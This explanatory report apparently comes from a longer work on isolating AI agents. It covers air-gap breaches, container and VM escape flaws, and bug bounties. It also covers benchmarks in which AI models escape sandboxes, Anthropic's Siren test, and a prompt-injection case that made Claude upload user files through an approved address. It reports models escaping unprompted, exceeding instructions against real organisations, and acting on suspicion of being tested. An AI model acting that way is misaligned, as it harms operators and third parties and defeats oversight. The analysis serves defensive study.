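In the most famous failure of an air gap, the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, could spread on USB drives through a Windows flaw that ran the malware as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents. Once it reached the right equipment, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Accounts differ on who first carried it in.

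Stuxnet carried its instructions with it, so its operators didn't need a connection to it during the attack. Stopping data from leaving, with a data diode or by searching staff on their way out, would not have saved the centrifuges.

Spies have a harder task because they need to get the stolen files back. Usually, the attacker first infects an office computer that has internet access. The malware copies itself to any USB drive plugged into that computer. If someone unaware of the infection later uses the drive on an air-gapped machine, the malware collects documents and hides them on the drive. When the drive returns to the office, the infected computer sends the documents to the attacker and may put new commands on the drive for the next trip.

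In *Jumping the Air Gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2021), the security firm ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built to cross air gaps. All 17 used USB drives to carry data and were built at least partly for spying. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' old feature for running programs automatically from a drive. ESET found no case of attackers using sound, radio or another physical effect to get data across the gap.

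Attackers were still using USB drives to breach air gaps long after Stuxnet had made the danger widely known. In 2024 ESET described a group it calls GoldenJackal, which used USB drives to steal files from air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and later, from 2022 to 2024, at a European government organisation.

Seventeen sets of malware in about fifteen years is a small number, but researchers probably miss many attacks on isolated computers because those computers don't send reports to security companies. Still, attackers needed specially designed malware and the unwitting help of somebody with access to the building, much more than they need to attack a machine on the internet.

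Operators can focus their effort on removable media, the route that attackers are known to have used. They can turn off unused USB ports, stop files from running automatically, and scan every drive on a separate machine first. They can also write data to a new disc and destroy the disc afterwards, so that it never goes back to a connected computer.

### Signals through the air

Researchers have found many other ways to get data out of an isolated computer. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published dozens, several with colleagues. In each demonstration, a program on the isolated computer deliberately varies something physical, such as the speed of a fan, and a nearby device picks up the changes. The table gives the best reported speeds for four of these methods and the time each would take to send a 256-bit encryption key.

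| What the program varies | Top speed | Greatest distance | Time to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, sensed by a neighbouring computer (2015) | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours |
| Fan noise, heard by a phone (2016) | 15 bits per minute | 8 m | 17 minutes |
| Radio waves from a display cable, received by a phone (2014) | 480 bits per second | 7 m | about half a second |
| Radio waves from memory chips, received by an antenna (2024) | 1,000 bits per second | 7 m | about a quarter of a second |

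The top data rate isn't always possible at the greatest distance. For example, the radio signal from memory chips had to carry data more slowly to reach seven metres.

All four methods need malware already on the isolated computer and a receiver within a few metres. The first requirement is very reassuring for an organisation protecting its own trusted machines, because an attacker has to get malware across the air gap before leaking anything. ESET's findings suggest that attackers who manage this have not needed these methods, because they could take data out on the same USB drive that they used to get in.

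An air gap around an untrusted program is different because the operator has deliberately put the possibly hostile code inside, so the first requirement is already met. The remaining protection is that no nearby device is receiving its signals. A concerned operator can keep phones and connected computers out of the room. Wheeler adds that shielding can block electromagnetic signals and that greater distance counters most other channels. Moving a computer across the room would defeat the heat channel, and such measures take little effort compared with proving that a hypervisor has no timing leaks.

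### Work that an air gap rules out

An air gap is the strongest barrier in common use. It removes remote attacks and, if the machine runs only the untrusted program, leaves no other workload on the machine to spy on. The remaining risk comes mostly from the objects people carry in and out, which are easier to check than millions of lines of kernel code.

The drawback of an air gap is that it rules out any work that needs a live connection. A coding agent in an air-gapped room can't download a missing software package, look something up online or test its program against an internet service. If the AI model that drives the agent runs on a company's servers, as it does in most commercial products, the agent can't work there at all, so the operator needs a model that can run on hardware inside the room.

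The NCSC's suggestion of downloading tools and information beforehand suits jobs with predictable needs. An analyst can load a malware sample and the software for studying it, then erase the machine. Software development is less predictable, and each forgotten package means another trip with a USB stick. Something hostile could cross on any of those trips, so a team that carries files in and out several times a day gets much less protection from its air gap than one that loads everything once and takes out only a short written result.

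## How often each barrier has been broken

Researchers and attackers have broken out of both containers and virtual machines, so a list of failures can't settle whether either is a security boundary. It helps more to know what went wrong each time, who was exposed and how soon they could get a fix. For containers, those answers depend largely on whether the fault was in the settings, the software that starts containers or the kernel.

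### Unsafe settings

Some container escapes exploit unsafe settings rather than flaws in code. Play with Docker, a free website for learning Docker, gave each visitor a container running in privileged mode. In January 2019 the security firm CyberArk showed that a visitor could take over the host server. The site's maintainers had fixed the problem by then, but anyone else who ran strangers' code in privileged containers had to notice the mistake themselves.

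A container's settings can also determine whether attackers can use a kernel flaw. CVE-2022-0492, a flaw from 2022, allowed escapes from some containers, but Docker's default protections blocked it. In June 2026, iThome's *容器逃逸* reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned that attackers were using the flaw, and that the security firm Kaspersky had linked it to attacks through software suppliers. By then, a container was at risk only if its operator had left the kernel unpatched for years and weakened the default protections.

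### Flaws in the software that starts containers

Docker and Kubernetes commonly use runc to start containers, so a flaw in it can affect many companies. Runc is a tempting target because it has the host's privileges while it handles files and settings that an attacker may control.

A flaw disclosed in February 2019 let a hostile container replace the host's copy of runc, which would then run the attacker's code as root. Another, disclosed in January 2024, left runc's access to a host folder open when the container's program started. The maintainers had fixes ready when they announced each flaw.

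The three flaws of November 2025 let an attacker make runc write to special files that control the host's kernel. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, told software suppliers about them on 16 October and the public on 5 November. According to CNCF (2025), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, an attacker had to get a container started with custom settings for attaching files, which could come from a Dockerfile. The flaws were therefore a serious danger to a service that built containers from strangers' Dockerfiles, but much less dangerous to a company that ran only its own containers.

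Repairs to this software don't always work the first time. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of the three flaws to an incomplete fix for another runc flaw from 2019. In September 2024, NVIDIA patched a severe escape in its container toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. The security firm Wiz, which had reported the flaw, found that containers could still escape after the patch. The two companies had closed the remaining hole by February 2025, as iThome also reported. Wiz disclosed another escape through the toolkit that July. Cloud providers that let customers run their own containers on shared AI servers were the most exposed.

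Operators can at least install these fixes quickly. They can usually replace runc without the restart that a new kernel requires.

### Azurescape

In 2021, researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft cloud service that runs customers' containers on servers Microsoft manages, was still using a version of runc from 2016. That version had the flaw disclosed in February 2019, and the researchers used the flaw to escape from their container.

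The researchers' escape reached a virtual machine that no other customer was using, so the escape alone put nobody else in danger. But the service's management software was sending that machine a credential with far more privileges than necessary. The researchers showed that an attacker could use it to take over the whole cluster, including other customers' containers. They called the attack Azurescape and described it as the first of its kind in a public cloud. Microsoft fixed the service, said it had found no sign that anyone's data had been accessed this way, and advised customers who might have been affected to replace their credentials.

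A tally would probably record Azurescape as a container escape, but that describes only the first step. Each customer had a separate kernel, but the attack did not have to break out of the virtual machine because it used a credential that worked on all the customers' machines.

### Flaws in the kernel

Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in March 2022, let an ordinary program alter the cached copies of files it was only allowed to read. On an unpatched machine, a program in a container could use the flaw to tamper with files that the host or other containers were also using. It affected Linux versions released since 2020. Max Kellermann found the flaw and reported it privately in February, and the kernel's developers released fixes within days.

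Copy Fail did similar damage four years later. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ‘Copy Fail’ Linux Vulnerability Begins* reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities two days after researchers disclosed it. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to patch. Microsoft had seen only limited use, mostly by people testing the published code, so the listing doesn't show that criminals were breaking out of containers on a large scale.

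Other serious kernel flaws followed that year. Dirty Frag, in May, again let a program alter cached files. GhostLock came in July, and Krčmář, in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*, credits Nebula Security with finding it. SCTPhantom came in August. It had been in Linux for 18 years and could let an attacker gain root access and escape a container, Antipov (2026) reported in *18 лет в ядре Linux*.

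Six more Linux flaws became public in October. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reports that one had a working exploit for gaining root access and no fix in the main version of the kernel. Even an operator who installed every update the day it came out would have been vulnerable for a while.

One sandbox company tested whether a separate kernel protects against Dirty Frag. Its post, *Dirty Frag*, reports that it ran the attack on a deliberately unpatched kernel and that its microVM contained it. After Copy Fail, E2B said that its microVMs' guest kernels left out the vulnerable feature. Both companies sell microVMs, so neither is neutral, but their results are what you would expect because each guest has its own file cache.

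### Virtual machines

The clearest evidence of real attacks on virtual machines concerns VMware. In March 2025 its owner, Broadcom, fixed three flaws in its virtualisation products and said attackers already appeared to be using them. An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine the flaws to take over the host. In January 2026 the security firm Huntress described attack tools that seemed to use the same three flaws, and found traces suggesting that work on the tools had begun by February 2024. If so, some customers may have been exposed for a year before a patch existed.

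VMware's server hypervisor, ESXi, failed again in May 2026 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for previously unknown flaws. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3M Paid, 47 Zero-Days* (2026) reports that a team from STARLabs broke out of the hypervisor and into another tenant's environment.

Two Amazon engineers also found a flaw in Linux's KVM by fuzzing. Roy (2026) announced it on 30 March in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*. An attacker could exploit it from any guest on an Intel or AMD machine that allowed nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). Linux distributors had known about it since 10 March, according to Solar Designer. In June, Hyunwoo Kim published ITScape, the first publicly documented escape from KVM on Arm processors.

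Kim disclosed Januscape on 6 July. It too depended on nested virtualisation, for which KVM maintains extra memory tables. KVM sometimes kept using part of a table after releasing the memory that held it, which let a guest corrupt the host kernel's memory. Kim (2026) wrote in *Januscape* that the flaw had been in KVM for about 16 years, affected both Intel and AMD machines, and threatened public clouds in particular. He had already used it to win Google's kvmCTF, a contest for breaking out of KVM. Google paid him $250,000, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The code he released could crash a host but not take it over.

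Januscape required root access in a virtual machine, which most cloud customers have. But Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, explains that customers were safe if their provider didn't allow nested virtualization. Ordinary containers couldn't reach the flaw either, because they lack permission to start virtual machines, though privileged containers might have that permission.

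Fixed kernels came out two days before the disclosure, but Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every version of Talos, a Linux distribution for Kubernetes, was still vulnerable. Ubuntu's fixes were still pending on 11 July. Operators without a fix could turn nesting off, though customers who needed it would lose it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said there were no known attacks.

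### PwnEscape

A flaw called PwnEscape, made public in October 2026, is a more serious problem for the microVMs that many AI companies use. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM and treats only the microVM as the security boundary. In August, Vercel offered prizes from a $1 million pool to anyone who could demonstrate a breakout, not just a theoretical weakness.

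In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo describes finding the flaw within three days using a research system built around an AI model. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel. The guest attached misleading information to its network packets, and the kernel acted on it without checking it properly. Each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory to the guest.

Vercel confirmed that this leak worked on its live service, but said no report showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that on his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo could also crash the host with two packets, and eventually gained administrator control of it. There is no sign that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack.

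PwnEscape weakens the argument that a microVM makes an attacker break two layers. Yibelo didn't have to take over Firecracker before attacking the host's kernel, because the host's kernel was already processing packets the guest had composed. Firecracker's jailer wouldn't have helped, since it has to let Firecracker send packets. A sandbox like Ghosh's, which has no simulated network card, would have avoided this attack path. The fix adds a check at five places in the networking code, and its author called it partial.

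### Why counting flaws misleads

Four of the named flaws of 2026 threatened containers (Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, GhostLock and SCTPhantom), and four threatened virtual machines on KVM (the March flaw, ITScape, Januscape and PwnEscape). This even split is weak evidence that virtual machines fail about as often as containers, because famous flaws are a poor sample. Complete counts have problems too.

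Projects report flaws differently. Since 2024, the Linux kernel's developers have issued an official vulnerability number for almost any bug fix that might affect security, which produces thousands a year. A company that sells a hypervisor may fix a similar bug without announcing it. The number of flaws found also depends on how many people are looking. BestHub's *Linux Kernel Maintainers Overwhelmed by AI‑Generated Reports, 5‑10 Daily* says the kernel's security team used to receive two or three reports a week and now gets 5–10 AI-generated ones a day. On the virtual machine side, Kim found ITScape and Januscape, as well as Dirty Frag, within about ten weeks, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*. KVM's cleaner record in earlier years may be partly because fewer people like Kim were examining it.

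Even with consistent reporting, it isn't obvious which barrier's total a flaw belongs in. KVM is part of Linux, so a search for Linux flaws will include Januscape, a KVM flaw that an ordinary container can't reach. PwnEscape is a flaw in Linux networking, but it became famous for an escape from a virtual machine.

Severity scores don't solve this. Different organisations gave Januscape scores from 7.8 to 9.3 out of 10, partly because they used different versions of the scoring system. PwnEscape also scored 9.3. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Copy Fail scored 7.8, but it is the only one of the three that attackers are known to have used.

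The biggest problem is reachability, meaning whether code in a given sandbox can trigger the flaw. Nanos (2026) argues in *When the bug is real but the path isn't* that ITScape was a real flaw but that a minimal virtual machine need not expose the path to it. He works for a company that sells minimal systems, but the principle applies widely. Two of the four KVM-related flaws needed nested virtualisation, and ITScape needed an Arm processor. But Copy Fail worked through Docker's default settings, and GhostLock was in locking code that operators can't simply block. Counting only the flaws an attacker can reach in a normal configuration gives virtual machines a larger advantage over containers than the raw list suggests.

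### What companies pay for an escape

Bug bounties offer another way to compare the barriers. If a company has to offer more for one kind of attack, that attack is probably harder to produce. Google runs bounty programs for attacks on both the Linux kernel (kernelCTF) and KVM (kvmCTF), which makes the two easier to compare.

In kernelCTF, a researcher starts as an ordinary user and has to become root. Google lists a base reward of $21,337 for breaking the latest long-term version of Linux. It adds $20,000 for a zero-day, a flaw that was neither fixed nor public when the researcher submitted it, and $10,000 if the attack works at least 90% of the time. It adds another $20,000 if the attack doesn't rely on creating user namespaces, which some containers block. In kvmCTF, only zero-days qualify.

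| Programme | Attack | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF | Reliable zero-day in the kernel | $51,337 |
| kernelCTF | The same, without creating user namespaces | $71,337 |
| kvmCTF | Full escape from a KVM guest | $250,000 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Escape from a KVM guest | $50,000 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Escape from VMware ESXi | $150,000 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Escape from Microsoft Hyper-V Client | $250,000 |
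| Vercel's challenge | Critical flaw in its sandbox | $25,000–50,000 |

Google therefore offers 3.5 to 5 times as much for a KVM escape as for a comparable kernel attack. The kernelCTF rules still mention older kernels, so some amounts may have changed. But Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) reports a $10,500 reward, which matches the lower of the two amounts in the rules for attacking Google's cloud kernel.

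The other rewards in the table make that ratio look less reliable. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, offered a fifth of what Google did for a KVM escape. According to Techzine, Vercel would pay at most $50,000 for a single flaw, less than Google's top reward for a kernel attack that doesn't involve a virtual machine. A reward depends on the sponsor's budget and priorities as well as the difficulty of the work, and some researchers enter contests for the publicity.

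kvmCTF also covers only part of what keeps a guest confined. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) requires a flaw in KVM itself, and Dark Reading notes that flaws originating in QEMU don't count. PwnEscape, a flaw in the host's networking code, presumably wouldn't have qualified either. An attacker can choose whichever part is weakest, so the cheapest escape from a real virtual machine may cost a good deal less than $250,000.

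The number of people who claim the rewards may be more informative than the amounts. Google had received 42 kernel exploits in an earlier programme before it launched kernelCTF (Google, 2023). Under the kernelCTF rules, Google pays only the first winner for each version of the long-term kernel and brings in a new version every two to four weeks, which makes sense only if it expects a steady supply of attacks. kvmCTF had no submissions when Dark Reading covered its launch in 2024, though that was very early. Vercel's challenge was widely publicised but produced only one critical finding.

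Together, the rewards and the reachable flaws support the usual ranking of virtual machines above ordinary containers. I trust that ranking more than any estimate of how many times more secure virtual machines are.

 

### Attacks that nobody reported

This evidence doesn't include attacks that went unnoticed. A successful escape may leave little trace, because an attacker who controls the host can also alter its logs. trackr.live reports a warning from the security company TuxCare that a competent attacker using Januscape could avoid the checks that write to the host's log, so a clean log doesn't rule out an attack. In the *Rain* experiments, Google's and Amazon's monitoring didn't detect the researchers' attack.

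The gap probably affects the records for containers and virtual machines unequally. Criminals who break out of containers to mine cryptocurrency use a lot of processor time, so someone eventually notices the higher bill. A spy agency with a working hypervisor escape has good reason to use it rarely and quietly, because a single discovery could lead to a patch. The VMware tools that Huntress found may have existed for a year before Broadcom announced the flaws. Attackers may therefore have escaped virtual machines more often than the public record shows, and nobody outside the groups that hold such tools can say how much more often.

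## Whether AI agents can break out of containers and virtual machines

McCune's $13 escape and Yibelo's discovery of PwnEscape suggest that AI is making it cheaper to find and exploit flaws. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) gives a third example. An AI system that the Chinese company Tencent built to hunt for kernel bugs helped find a Linux flaw about nine years old. In one set-up, the flaw let a guest tamper with its virtual machine monitor on the host.

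In each case, people chose the target and directed the work. To learn whether an agent can get out of a sandbox by itself, researchers have put agents inside one and asked them to escape.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

In 2026 researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container escape tasks (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). For each task, the researchers save a secret phrase in a file on a virtual machine and start a container there in which they have deliberately left a known weakness. The agent gets a command line inside the container, usually as root, and succeeds only if it submits the secret phrase. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't harm the computer running the test.

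The agent is told that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness to look for. Nobody watches for attacks or tries to stop them. The only limit is on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the agent cannot keep trying indefinitely.

Four tasks involve Kubernetes, eight involve the software and settings that run containers, and six involve the kernel and what the host shares with the container. A security expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. Two other experts rated them independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points.

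### The first results

The researchers ran each model five times on each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. Many runs cost about $1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in about half its runs.

| Level | What an escape takes | Expert's estimated time | Tasks | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spotting an obvious mistake in the settings | Under 10 minutes | 3 | Nearly every run |
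| 2 | A well-known technique | 10–30 minutes | 3 | Nearly every run |
| 3 | Knowledge of a specific flaw, or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 7 | 40% each |
| 4 | Research and an attack in several stages | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 2 | None |
| 5 | Deep understanding of the kernel or runtime | 1–2 hours | 3 | None |

The zero success rates at the two hardest levels do not show that the models cannot escape, because each model had only 25 runs there. A model that succeeded one time in ten would fail all 25 about 7% of the time. Success rates also rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the token limit, so Marchand and colleagues warned against treating a task as safe only because no model had solved it within a given limit.

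When told which weakness was present, Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on the hard tasks, but GPT-5 gained little once it had a reasonable number of tokens. For Opus at least, much of the difficulty was in finding the weakness. A public security notice gives an attacker similar information.

GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, succeeded in only 27% of its runs. In 92% of its failures it stopped before it ran out of tokens, and in many runs it refused to continue without authorisation. A low score can therefore reflect refusals, which an attacker might be able to overcome, rather than a lack of skill.

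The models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't intended. Two relied on the virtual machine's default login details, which the team had forgotten to change. The researchers closed these routes, but AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* acknowledges that such gaps appear easily even when security-conscious people build the container.

### Mythos Preview and the crashed sandboxes

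The results were out of date within about two months. The researchers tested several newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5.

| Model | Failed runs, out of 90 | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
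| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

The larger token budget makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement over Opus 4.5 came from the model itself. But the other three models had the same budget and failed about twice as often as Mythos Preview, so the extra tokens can't be the whole explanation. At the same price per token, a run that used the full 100 million tokens would cost 40 times as much as one that used 2.5 million, although an agent can stop as soon as it succeeds.

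In the crashed runs, the agent's own attack broke the sandbox, usually early on, and left the agent unable to continue. Mythos Preview failed only in these runs. Marchand and colleagues counted the crashes as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and cut the agent off.

That is a fair way to score an escape, but a crash can also do damage. Across all the new models, 18 of the 75 crashes brought down the virtual machine, including the kernel the container was using. On a server running containers for fifty customers, a crash like that would stop every container.

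### What a test of known weaknesses can prove

An operator who leaves one of these weaknesses open should expect a capable agent to find and use it. The mistakes at levels 1 and 2 include running a container in privileged mode and giving it access to Docker's control socket. People make these mistakes in practice. Daytona, for example, uses privileged mode.

The results don't show that an agent can escape from a patched and hardened container, because none of the tasks used one. The newest flaw in the set is in runc and dates from January 2024, and the oldest technique dates from 2014. Some tasks also gave the container privileges it didn't need or switched off seccomp. One used CVE-2022-0492, which Docker's default settings block, so its container must have had weaker protection than the default.

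Marchand and colleagues chose known flaws because a fixed set lets them compare models over time. Many of those flaws have public write-ups that a model could have learned from in training. Exploiting them still takes skill, especially when the published attack needs adapting, but it is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has described. AISI also keeps a private set of tests, so the public benchmark may not reflect everything AISI knows about agents' abilities.

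The researchers recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and cite earlier NCSC advice that a hypervisor should be the bare minimum. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, by showing that mistakes and missed updates are dangerous. That is a good reason to add a second barrier if you expect some of either.

The isolation company Edera has since run the benchmark against its own product and reported zero escapes in *Container Escape Benchmark*. This is weak evidence that the product would stop a new attack, because Edera had an interest in the result and the flaws were already public.

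### The hardened containers that held

A smaller experiment by the security company Escape did include hardened containers. Arnaud Fanthomme, a research scientist at Escape, described it in an article the company paid Help Net Security to publish.

Escape built eleven containers. Nine were misconfigured, and the other two were the same hardened container, run once under runc and once under gVisor. The agents had to read a file on the host. The researchers told them that the exercise was authorised and that they would have to escape, but not which container they were in. Four Claude models made 63 attempts in total, with a limit of $2 each.

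Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight faulty containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the smallest model, escaped from the five easiest, each on its first attempt, in less than four minutes and for under 30 cents. No model escaped from either hardened container.

The contrast supports the argument for hardening. With the same instructions and budget, the same models escaped at little cost from containers that had security mistakes, but failed to escape from those that didn't. This also suggests that the high scores at *SandboxEscapeBench*'s easy levels depend heavily on deliberately planted mistakes.

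But the sample is small. Opus 5 tried the main set of containers three times and the other models apparently tried it once each, which would make six attempts on each hardened container. An agent with a one-in-four chance of escaping on each attempt would still fail all six about 18% of the time.

The attempts were also brief. When one of the stronger models couldn't solve a container, it tried seven to 22 things before stopping. Two dollars is enough to look for a known mistake, but probably not to find a new kernel flaw and build an attack with it. McCune's escape cost more than six times that, even though he already knew which flaw he wanted to use. Escape's result therefore shows that hardening raises the price above $2, but not by how much.

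### A long attempt on a virtual machine

Trail of Bits gave an agent much more time. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, broke out of his virtual machine three times, the last time using previously unreported flaws.

The virtual machine ran under QEMU on his ordinary development computer, which had an older version of Debian Linux. He had turned off the processor protections against attacks like Spectre. He also started the agent outside the virtual machine and gave it a login to the system inside, because he expected that its escape attempts would crash the virtual machine. When the agent crashed the whole computer instead, he restarted the computer by hand.

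Some of this helped the agent, because a program that starts outside can examine the host's software directly, whereas a confined program has to work out what is there. The missing processor protections probably mattered less, since Dinaburg says the agent tried to exploit them but found the results too unreliable. He also counts the first of the three as an escape although it ended in a crash, reasoning that a little more work would have fixed the crash.

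Dinaburg updated his system after the first escape and rebuilt the virtualisation software from its latest source after the second, so the third is hard to blame on outdated software. It is the strongest evidence here that an agent can find its own way through a barrier when no one has left a known weakness for it. Installing every update may therefore not be enough to contain an agent with this much skill and time.

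These two experiments do not show that a hardened container is stronger than a virtual machine. Escape's agents stopped after a few attempts on a $2 budget, while GPT-5.6-Cyber specialised in this work and could keep going for about 12 hours. A hardened container still exposes the host's kernel directly, so there is little reason to think it would have lasted longer against the same effort than the virtual machine did.

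The result also doesn't transfer directly to microVMs, which leave out most of what QEMU simulates. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained, and recommends small attack surfaces and fast patching. Both should still help, because they leave the agent fewer flaws to find and less time to use each one.

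AI has therefore made the most difference to barriers that relied on attackers lacking skill or patience. An unpatched container, always unsafe against experts, is now unsafe against anyone who can spend a few dollars on a model. Escaping a well-maintained barrier has probably become cheaper too, but these tests don't measure that.

### Whether an agent would try

In all these experiments, the agent was told to escape. An agent fixing a bug or updating a server has no such instruction, so the risk also depends on whether it tries to escape. It may try without meaning any harm. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, and *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 while working on a cybersecurity benchmark.

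Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure this tendency. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the test gives an agent a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful outside, such as a file or a password. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren uses 26 kinds of sandbox, including containers, gVisor and virtual machines, in more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may tell the agent that the job is urgent, but they never ask or permit it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one.

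Siren separately records whether the agent reached outside, whether it used what it found, and whether that use was misaligned, meaning the agent had no reasonable authority for it. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5.

The newer models are more capable, so this is good evidence that an agent can become better at escaping while becoming less inclined to do harm with what it finds. But Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, so it's harder to predict whether it will carry over to the next model.

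Models also reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. For Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands cut misaligned use to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. These measures take far fewer resources than a new kind of sandbox, although Anthropic says they don't replace fixing the sandbox itself.

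The low rates may partly reflect models recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate set of behavioural tests. Anthropic found signs in 43% of those transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Anthropic says little about how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction, so the Siren results could be too optimistic.

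Behaviour outside Siren is another reason for caution, at least about the older model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model didn't need to break through a barrier to do this, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

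Even if agents seldom reach outside their sandboxes, a company that runs enough of them can have many incidents. If one run in 10,000 takes place in a sandbox with an opening that the agent notices, a million runs a day would create 100 opportunities. Agents that reached outside a quarter of the time would do so 25 times a day, and a 1% rate of misaligned use would mean one case a day. The real numbers could be very different, since Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting and Anthropic warns against reading the resulting rates as real-world probabilities.

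Siren also measures what a model does when nobody hostile is directing it. If an attacker controls the agent's instructions, or gets it to obey malicious text in a document, the agent may not show its usual restraint. An operator who expects that kind of attack has to choose a barrier based on what the agent could do if it tried.

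## The openings a sandbox needs: network, credentials and files

An agent can do serious harm without escaping its sandbox. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a microVM, gives it a product's source code and lets it use the internet to install software. An attacker hides an instruction in a bug report, telling the agent to send the code to an outside server. If the agent obeys, it leaks the code without ever leaving the microVM.

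Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control over egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, "contains the process, not its consequences". A stronger claim is that what the operator lets the sandbox reach matters more than whether it is a container or a virtual machine. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, which sells a sandbox with egress controls, but other companies' experience supports much of the argument.

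In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A stronger barrier between the models and the host would not have closed that connection.

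### Outbound network access

A coding agent may need the network to copy a project, install packages or deliver its results. With unrestricted access, it can also send out anything it can read, take instructions from an attacker or attack other computers.

The usual remedy is to refuse all connections by default and allow only the few that the job needs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, starts every sandbox without internet access. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that at the stricter of its two levels, whoever launches a test must either list the permitted sites by exact name or deliberately allow the whole internet. The test can't add to the list, which is useful when the person launching it didn't write it.

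Access can also be temporary. Tuttle suggests letting a sandbox install packages during a trusted set-up stage, then cutting off its access to package sites before any untrusted code runs. This approach, like downloading everything before working in an air-gapped room, suits predictable jobs better than software development.

Even a short list of approved sites can allow more than the operator intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic, describes how an outside researcher used hidden instructions in a file to make Claude upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now regards approving a site as allowing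 everything a program can do there, and its filter accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers found a similar problem in Vercel's sandbox, which let data leave through an approved server, and that Vercel did not yet have a fix.

Some network connections are easy to overlook. Before a program contacts a website, it normally looks up the site's numerical address, and the lookup can carry information to an outside server. A sandbox that blocks everything except these lookups can still leak information. AI companies also offer tools, such as web search, that run on the companies' own servers. The sandbox's firewall can't control these tools, so METR advises treating them as network access.

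### Shared services and OpenAI's July 2026 incident

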